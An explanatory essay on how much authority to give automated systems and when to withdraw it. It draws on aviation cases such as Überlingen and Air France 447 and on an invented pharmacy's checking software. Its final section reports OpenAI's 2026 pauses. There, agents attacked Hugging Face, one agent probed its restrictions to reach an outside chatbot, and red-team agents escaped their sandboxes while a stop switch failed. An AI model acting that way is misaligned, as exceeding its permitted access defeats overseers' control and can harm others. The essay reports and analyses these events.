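In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a hard turn, and his F-16 dived from about 17,000 feet at more than 600 knots. His instructor, in another aircraft, shouted at him over the radio to recover. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system pulled it out of the dive, and the student regained consciousness and survived. By the early 2020s Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credited it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The company has an interest in the count, and someone has to judge each time that the pilot wouldn't have recovered without help, though that is hard to doubt in the 2016 case.

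Pilots accept a machine that takes the controls partly because of how its designers ordered their priorities. The system must first do no harm, then stay out of the pilot's way, and only then prevent a collision. It therefore acts later than almost any pilot would, so a pilot flying low on purpose seldom notices it. A conscious pilot can also override it, so the machine's action stands unless the pilot intervenes.

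Speed alone doesn't justify giving a task to a machine, because the harm from acting unnecessarily varies by task. An unnecessary pull-up usually does little harm, but an unnecessary missile launch can kill. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire and little information with which to question the classification. MCAS, Boeing's flight-control software, acted by itself and caused harm by acting when nothing was wrong with the aircraft's flight. Before giving a machine a task because it's fast, the people responsible should work out what happens if it acts when it shouldn't.

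Whoever assigns a task should also ask whether it has to be done so fast. A pharmacy may have only seconds to stop an infusion pump that is running at ten times the right rate, so the pump should stop itself. But a person could have checked the setting an hour earlier, when there was time to think.

### The Überlingen collision

The hardest cases arise when a person and a machine both have authority over the same task and disagree. Such a disagreement contributed to a midair collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, on the night of July 1, 2002.

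A Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board, including 45 schoolchildren. A DHL Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet, on paths that crossed. Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, managed that airspace from its centre in Zurich.

The controller, Peter Nielsen, was working there alone at two workstations because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice Skyguide had tolerated at night for years. He was also busy with a delayed aircraft approaching another airport. Because of maintenance, the system that would normally have warned him of the conflict on his screen was unavailable, and so was the main telephone line. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and called him 11 times but couldn't get through.

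Both aircraft carried TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. It detects nearby aircraft by exchanging radio signals with them and gives the crew a spoken instruction if a collision is likely. When both aircraft have it, the two units coordinate, so one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". The system works independently of ground controllers, and Nielsen couldn't see its instructions.

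Nielsen noticed the conflict 43 seconds before the collision and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's TCAS issued an instruction to climb, while the Boeing's issued an instruction to descend, which its pilots followed. In the Tupolev, the co-pilot pointed out that the system was saying "climb", but the crew had already begun to descend. Nielsen, who had heard no reply, repeated his instruction and told them that the other aircraft was on their right, when it was on their left. The Boeing's crew reported that they were descending because of TCAS, but Nielsen didn't take in the message. The Tupolev kept descending, even when its TCAS called for a faster climb. The aircraft collided at about 34,900 feet, and all 71 people died.

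Either instruction would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had followed the same source. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet, so if the Boeing had waited for the controller and stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed well below it.

| | Boeing follows TCAS and descends | Boeing waits for the controller and stays level |
|---|---|---|
| **Tupolev follows TCAS and climbs** | The aircraft move apart | The Tupolev passes above |
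| **Tupolev follows the controller and descends** | Both descend and collide | The Tupolev passes below |

The German investigators found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's flight manual described the controller as the most important protection against collisions and TCAS as a backup, so the crew had some reason to obey Nielsen. A similar conflict had already led to a near miss between two Japan Airlines jets in January 2001. One crew descended on a controller's instruction, against its TCAS, and the other descended in line with its TCAS. About 100 people were hurt.

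In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization changed its rules so that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction immediately, even if a controller has told them to do something else, unless following the TCAS instruction would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the TCAS instruction. Once a crew reports a TCAS instruction, the controller must stop trying to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

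The aftermath of the crash complicates Elish's account. In 2004 a man whose wife and two children had died in the crash killed Nielsen at his home. But in 2007 a Swiss court extended blame beyond the nearest human, convicting four Skyguide employees, including managers, of negligent homicide.

### Deciding in advance who overrules whom

The 2003 rule makes sense even if TCAS is sometimes wrong. At such short range, TCAS has more recent information than a controller, whose radar picture updates only every few seconds, and it coordinates its instructions to the two aircraft. But these advantages help only if both crews know beforehand which source to follow. If each crew decides for itself, both may choose reasonably and still descend together. The rule therefore has to be the same for everyone, and manuals, training and controllers' procedures have to agree with it. It also needs a short list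 of exceptions, because an aircraft about to stall can't safely follow an instruction to climb.

The pharmacy can usually use a simpler rule, because stopping an order is usually safe. Its managers can let either the pharmacist or the software put a hold on a chemotherapy order and require both to clear it before release. An aircraft in flight can't stop to wait for agreement, so one party must have authority over the other. Similarly, the stop button in Article 14 only helps when the system can stop safely.

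Even in the pharmacy, delay is sometimes dangerous. Suppose a patient has received too much methotrexate, a chemotherapy drug, and urgently needs an antidote, but the software holds the order because the dose is unusually large. A pharmacist alone at 3 a.m. shouldn't have to work out whether she's allowed to overrule it. The managers could decide beforehand that she may immediately release any drug on a written emergency list, and a second pharmacist would review the case in the morning. Any other held order would wait until a second pharmacist agreed to release it. The managers also need to check that the supplier's manual and the hospital's policy don't give her conflicting instructions.

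## Starting, widening and withdrawing the system's authority

The managers of the invented pharmacy know which orders the software may check and who can overrule it on a single order. They still have to decide how it gets that authority and how it can lose it. Handing over every refill at once would be risky even after good test results, because the test used past orders and the pharmacists have never worked with the software. It's safer to give the software authority in stages and to write down, before the first stage, what would lead the managers to withdraw it.

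### From silent running to acting alone

In the first stage, silent running, the software checks live orders, but nobody sees its answers until the pharmacist has made her own decision. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) describes the same approach for spacecraft, where the system works out what it would do but does not do it. NASA introduced AEGIS, software that chooses targets for a Mars rover's instruments, in this way. It uploaded AEGIS to the rover Opportunity in December 2009, almost six years after the landing, when the main mission was over and the team could accept more risk. AEGIS planned more and more of the steps before the team let it carry out an observation. It has been in routine use on the later rover Curiosity since May 2016.

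Silent running needs an exception for dangerous errors. If the software flags a tenfold overdose that the pharmacist has passed, someone has to see the flag before the drug leaves the pharmacy. Managers can also learn from such cases what their pharmacists miss.

For refills, this stage can be short. An unchecked refill costs $0.50 on average and checking it with the software costs $0.10, so the software is worth using if it lets through fewer than 8 harmful errors per 1,000 refills. If it missed 10 harmful errors in 5,000 refills, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 3.4 per 1,000, well below that limit.

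In the second stage the software advises and the pharmacist decides. A person with advice can do worse than one without it, so she should still record her own answer before seeing the software's. This stage shows how she reacts when the software is wrong and how many false alarms she can tolerate. The managers should measure the software's accuracy before this stage begins, because once it does, her final decisions depend partly on the software's answers.

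In the third stage, the software acts alone on low-criticality tasks. The pharmacy could start with one clinic's refills, on the day shift, leaving out insulin and blood thinners. For more dangerous tasks, engineers can sometimes test the software in a safer setting first. Hobbs and colleagues describe tests in which two spacecraft 50 kilometres apart behave as if they were 1 kilometre apart. The pharmacy's software could likewise release chemotherapy orders in a copy of the records system while the real orders wait for a pharmacist.

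The fourth stage widens that authority, and the managers should decide what evidence this requires before they see any results. Otherwise one good month may persuade them. A good record on refills isn't evidence for chemotherapy, where the break-even formula allows an error rate of at most 0.00102. If the new version's true rate is 0.0008, showing that it meets this limit would take about 60,000 chemotherapy orders, or ten years at 500 orders a month.

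Testing with planted errors is much quicker. One order in 100 arrives with a harmful error, so a rate of 0.0008 missed errors per order means the software misses 8% of harmful errors. The limit is just over 10%. About 600 planted errors would be enough to distinguish the software's miss rate from the limit, provided the planted errors resemble real ones.

The last step in the plan is to define what withdraws the authority. For the pharmacy, the list might be:

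- the count of missed errors reaches an alarm level
- the software does something outside its permissions, even once
- the monitoring stops working, for example because nobody has audited any orders for a month
- the supplier changes the software, or the orders change noticeably
- nobody is available who could take over.

Each item needs a fallback, because withdrawing the software is only as safe as whatever replaces it. If the managers switch it off on a night shift with no pharmacist, refills go out unchecked, with five times as many harmful errors as the first version lets through.

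### Three published schemes

Hobbs and colleagues, writing for a group from the US Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, grade a system on two nine-level scales. The readiness scale describes how mature the system is, from an idea to a record of successful missions. The trust scale describes who finds its performance acceptable and understandable, starting with the designer and reaching a tester at level 3, an operator in a simulation at level 5, and the whole community of operators at level 9. People are overconfident in a system that scores high on trust and low on readiness.

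The definitions contain no rule for moving a system to a lower level. The top trust level also depends on people's acceptance of the system, so a popular system with a poor error rate might reach it, while one stubborn operator could keep a good system from doing so. In the scheme's only worked example, a hypothetical satellite docking, a spacecraft at level 8 works out each phase of its approach and then asks permission to fly it.

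Baber, Waterson and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function*, let trust in each team member rise and fall during a mission. They score each member on capability, predictability and integrity, meaning here keeping to the team's goals and to legal and ethical limits. If the most suitable member has a low score, the task may go to the next most suitable. They tried this in a simulated maze with four software agents. Some squares were tokens for one agent and traps for others, so an agent could pursue its own goal at the team's expense. The combined score moved up and down as intended. However, they based the capability scores on their own assumptions and report no comparison with a fixed allocation. The integrity score is still a useful idea because it could cover unauthorised actions, which an error rate leaves out.

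The third scheme has the most mathematics. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, treats authority as a weight *α* between 0 and 1. The organisation acts on

*α* × (the AI's recommendation) + (1 − *α*) × (the reference recommendation),

where the reference comes from a method it has already validated. If the pharmacy's usual method says to stock 200 packs of a drug, the AI says 400 and *α* is 0.25, the pharmacy buys 250. The policy chooses *α* to give the best long-run result after several penalties. The main one is for Belief-at-Risk:

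BaR = *H* × (1 + *D*) × *C*.

*H* measures how uncertain the organisation is about its situation, from 0 to 1. *D* measures how far its beliefs have just shifted, and *C* is the expected loss. If the pharmacy sees a steady 10% chance of a shortage that would cause a loss of 10 units, BaR is about 0.47. If news raises the chance to 40%, BaR jumps to about 5.1, which lowers *α*. But if the pharmacy became certain of the shortage, *H* would be zero and so would BaR, even though the expected loss would be at its highest. A separate penalty for operational risk would then have to restrain the AI.

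The AI's stated confidence does not change *α* by itself, but better evidence raises it. This is sensible because stated confidence can be a poor guide to accuracy. In simulated investing, the policy protected the organisation well from an AI that broke down. Following the AI alone lost 2.5% a year on average, while investing under the policy gained 5.6%, about as much as the reference method. With an excellent AI, investing under the policy gained 6.1% a year, compared with 8.9% for following the AI alone.

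Dixon also replayed historical market data with stored AI outputs, altered to be more or less reliable. The average weight was 0.17 for the least reliable outputs and 0.54 for the most reliable. With the most reliable outputs, the policy's return per unit of risk was 0.39, compared with 1.56 for the AI alone. Cutting the Belief-at-Risk penalty to a fifth raised the policy's figure only to 0.63. Dixon calls the policy the strongest general-purpose one of the six he compared, but that ranking relies heavily on a score that includes the kind of penalties the policy was built to minimise. A blend also doesn't suit yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to release an order.

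| Scheme | What raises authority | What lowers it | Where anyone has tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness levels | Passing tests, then acceptance by testers and operators | No rule in the definitions | On paper, for a hypothetical docking |
| Ladder of trust | A higher score for capability, predictability and integrity | A lower score | A simulated maze |
| Bayesian policy | Better evidence from the AI | A situation that is more uncertain, less stable or more costly | Simulations and replayed market data |

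None of the three has governed a working system, so the pharmacy can borrow their ideas but has to set its own numbers.

### A monitoring rule for the pharmacy

The first version of the software has an error rate of 0.0020, so if it checked all 10,000 orders a month, it should miss about 20 harmful errors in an average month. The managers need an alarm threshold high enough that chance variation rarely triggers it, but low enough to catch a real change. A threshold of 32 misses a month works well. If the rate is still 0.0020, the count reaches 32 in 0.8% of months, or about once in ten years. If the rate has doubled, the count reaches 32 in about 91% of months. If the rate has risen by only half, the count reaches 32 in 38% of months, so a smaller change takes longer to detect.

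The rule works only if someone counts the misses. An order with a missed error looks like any other cleared order until somebody rechecks it. If the managers relied on complaints, and complaints revealed only one miss in four, a doubled error rate would produce about 10 known misses a month and the alarm would almost never go off.

Auditing every order would cost $40,000 a month and leave little reason to have the software. The managers can audit a random sample instead, but then they have to lower the alarm, and it becomes much weaker:

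| Orders audited each month | Expected misses | Alarm level | Months with a false alarm | Months with an alarm if the rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 | 32 | 0.8% | 91% |
| 5,000 | 10 | 19 | 0.7% | 62% |
| 2,000 | 4 | 10 | 0.8% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 7 | 0.5% | 11% |

With 1,000 audited orders, a doubled rate would go unnoticed for nine months on average. The auditors' own mistakes weaken the rule further. If they find only four in five of the misses, even a full audit would reach the alarm level of 32 in only about half the months with a doubled rate. The managers should therefore base the alarm on what their auditors normally find.

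An audit is inefficient because 99 of every 100 orders contain no error to miss. Planting errors avoids this problem. The first version misses about 20 of every 100 harmful errors. If the managers plant 100 errors a month and set an alarm at 32 misses, it will go off by chance in about 0.3% of months, and in 96% of months if the software starts to miss twice as many. This works better than auditing all 10,000 orders. But planted errors reveal only failures on the kinds of error somebody thought to plant. A random audit can also detect a new kind of error or a rise in the number of wrong orders arriving, so the pharmacy needs both.

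The right response to the alarm depends on how critical the task is. If the software's error rate doubled to 0.0040, the break-even loss would fall from $3,900 to $1,300, still far above the $50 cost of a refill error. Judged by cost, the software should keep handling refills while someone looks for the cause, unless the problem is likely to get worse. For chemotherapy, if the new version's error rate doubled from 0.0008 to 0.0016, the cost per order would rise from about $160 to $320, compared with $204 for a pharmacist, so the managers should withdraw the software from those orders at once.

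Unfortunately, chemotherapy is also where real orders give the weakest signal. With 500 orders a month, the new version should miss an error only about once in ten weeks. An alarm at three misses in a month would have the usual false-alarm rate but would catch a doubling of the miss rate in only 5% of months. The managers would have to rely mainly on planted errors.

### When an update or new users void the evidence

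All of these counts describe one version of the software, used by particular people on particular orders. Hobbs and colleagues summarise a scale for machine learning in which any change to a level 9 system returns it to level 7. This is a reasonable compromise, because a changed system doesn't have to start from nothing but does lose the standing it earned in operation.

The pharmacy can re-test an update cheaply by running the old and new versions on the same month of orders and having pharmacists review only the orders on which the two disagree. If they disagree on 150 orders, the review costs $600. The review shows whether the new version is better or worse than the old one, but not which errors both versions miss. The managers also need a contract that requires the supplier to announce changes, since a supplier that runs the software on its own computers can replace it overnight.

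A change of users can do as much damage as a change of software. The catch rate measured on experienced pharmacists is a poor guide to the rate for newcomers, who haven't learned where the software tends to fail. Doctors are also users, and if they write orders less carefully because they know that software will check them, two orders in 100 might arrive with a harmful error instead of one. The same software would then let through twice as many errors.

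### Air France 447 and the sudden handover

Withdrawing a system's authority hands its task to a person, who may not be ready for it. That happened on Air France Flight 447 in 2009, after the airspeed sensors iced up and the autopilot disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The captain was resting, so two co-pilots had to take over.

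The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000, lost speed and stalled. The airspeed readings were wrong for only about a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

The stall warning may have misled the pilots. It stopped when the measured airspeed fell so low that the computers rejected the reading, and started again when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response to the stall. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise and kept control, so the sudden handover didn't make the crash inevitable. But French investigators found that these co-pilots had never been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed.

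*The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction* (Saghafian, Moltubakk and colleagues, 2023) reviews 14 empirical studies, mostly of cars and aircraft, in which control could shift between person and machine during a task. Common triggers are a critical event, worse performance, physical signs of strain in the operator, and a malfunction. A malfunction is the hardest for the person, who gets the task just when it has become abnormal. People who have relied heavily on the automation may struggle to regain control when they suddenly realise that they must take over.

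The review also compares systems in which the machine decides when to shift control with systems in which the person decides. Performance in normal conditions tended to be better when the machine decided, though a few studies found no significant difference. Making the decision themselves helped people keep their manual skills and awareness of the situation, but they could fail to notice that they needed help until it was too late. Frequent shifts also disrupted people's work.

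A handover is much easier if the task can wait safely. Software on Curiosity checks the rover's state eight times a second while it drives and stops it if, for instance, it tilts too far. The rover can then stay parked until it gets instructions, whereas an airliner can't stop in mid-air. The pharmacy is more like the rover, because if its software fails, every unchecked order can stay on hold while a named pharmacist confirms that she has taken over and deals with the urgent ones first. She needs to know why the software stopped and have a list of the orders it had already cleared, because the same fault may have affected them.

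Going back to manual checking also requires that three or four more pharmacists can come in to help her. The pharmacy receives about 333 orders a day, and if each check takes five minutes, that is nearly 28 hours of work.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

People may also be worse at the task than they were before the machine took it over, as Bainbridge warned. The best-known recent evidence comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. Four Polish centres began using AI at the end of 2021 to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Afterwards the date of the examination determined whether the doctor had the AI's help. The researchers compared examinations without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after:

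| | Colonoscopies | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

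The study was observational, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, against 795 in the first, and busier doctors may find less. AI usually helps doctors find more adenomas, yet the detection rate with AI (bottom row) was lower than the earlier rate without it. Perhaps the doctors had become worse at examinations both with and without AI, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. Three months is also a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may have got used to waiting for the AI to point things out, in which case their performance could recover quickly.

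No randomised follow-up appears to have settled the question by late 2026. A better test would be to randomly assign some doctors to use AI for a year and others to work without it, then have both groups examine similar patients unaided.

An employer shouldn't wait for that result before protecting its fallback. Lost skill and lost attention do the same harm when the system fails, and practice is a sensible precaution against both. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allowed.

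The invented pharmacy can combine practice with monitoring. If ten pharmacists share a monthly audit of 1,000 orders, each checks 100 without seeing the software's answer. The audit has to include chemotherapy orders and some planted errors, because refills alone wouldn't maintain the skills that matter most. The managers can then compare each year's unaided miss rate with the 10% they measured before the software arrived.

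An audit of that size adds $0.40 to the cost of each order and lowers the break-even loss from $3,900 to $3,500. For refills, it would make the software slightly more expensive than no check ($0.60 against $0.50), so the managers may prefer to audit fewer refills and more critical orders.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI twice withdrew authority from its own AI systems in 2026. In July, its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The next month, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources into safety. According to OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra*, its largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28.

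The second pause followed an incident on September 20. An agent in a training exercise was supposed to search for information without using the internet. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, the agent failed to find what it needed, began probing its restrictions, reached an outside chatbot and sent it 18 requests for help. An automatic switch failed to stop the run, and staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tried further attacks on the system. The company expected to have to pause again as other problems emerged, according to Condon (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

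That pause ended on October 1, when OpenAI resumed training with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said the pause lasted 11 days, a figure that counts from the incident itself. On November 24, Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reported no general suspension. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra a week earlier, after holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. However, people at OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing whether to keep some future models inside the laboratories or stop training more advanced ones.

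OpenAI did some of this well. It stated conditions for restarting and found weaknesses through tests during the pause. Teams of agents escaped their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet, partly through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI says it fixed them.

But the automatic stop failed when it was needed, and the company itself judged whether it had met its conditions. METR and Redwood Research, which had found other weaknesses in a review earlier in the year, said they had not verified OpenAI's fixes for those weaknesses. The pharmacy's managers can easily avoid both problems by testing the software's stop switch on a quiet afternoon each month and letting someone who doesn't benefit from the software's savings decide when it may be used again.
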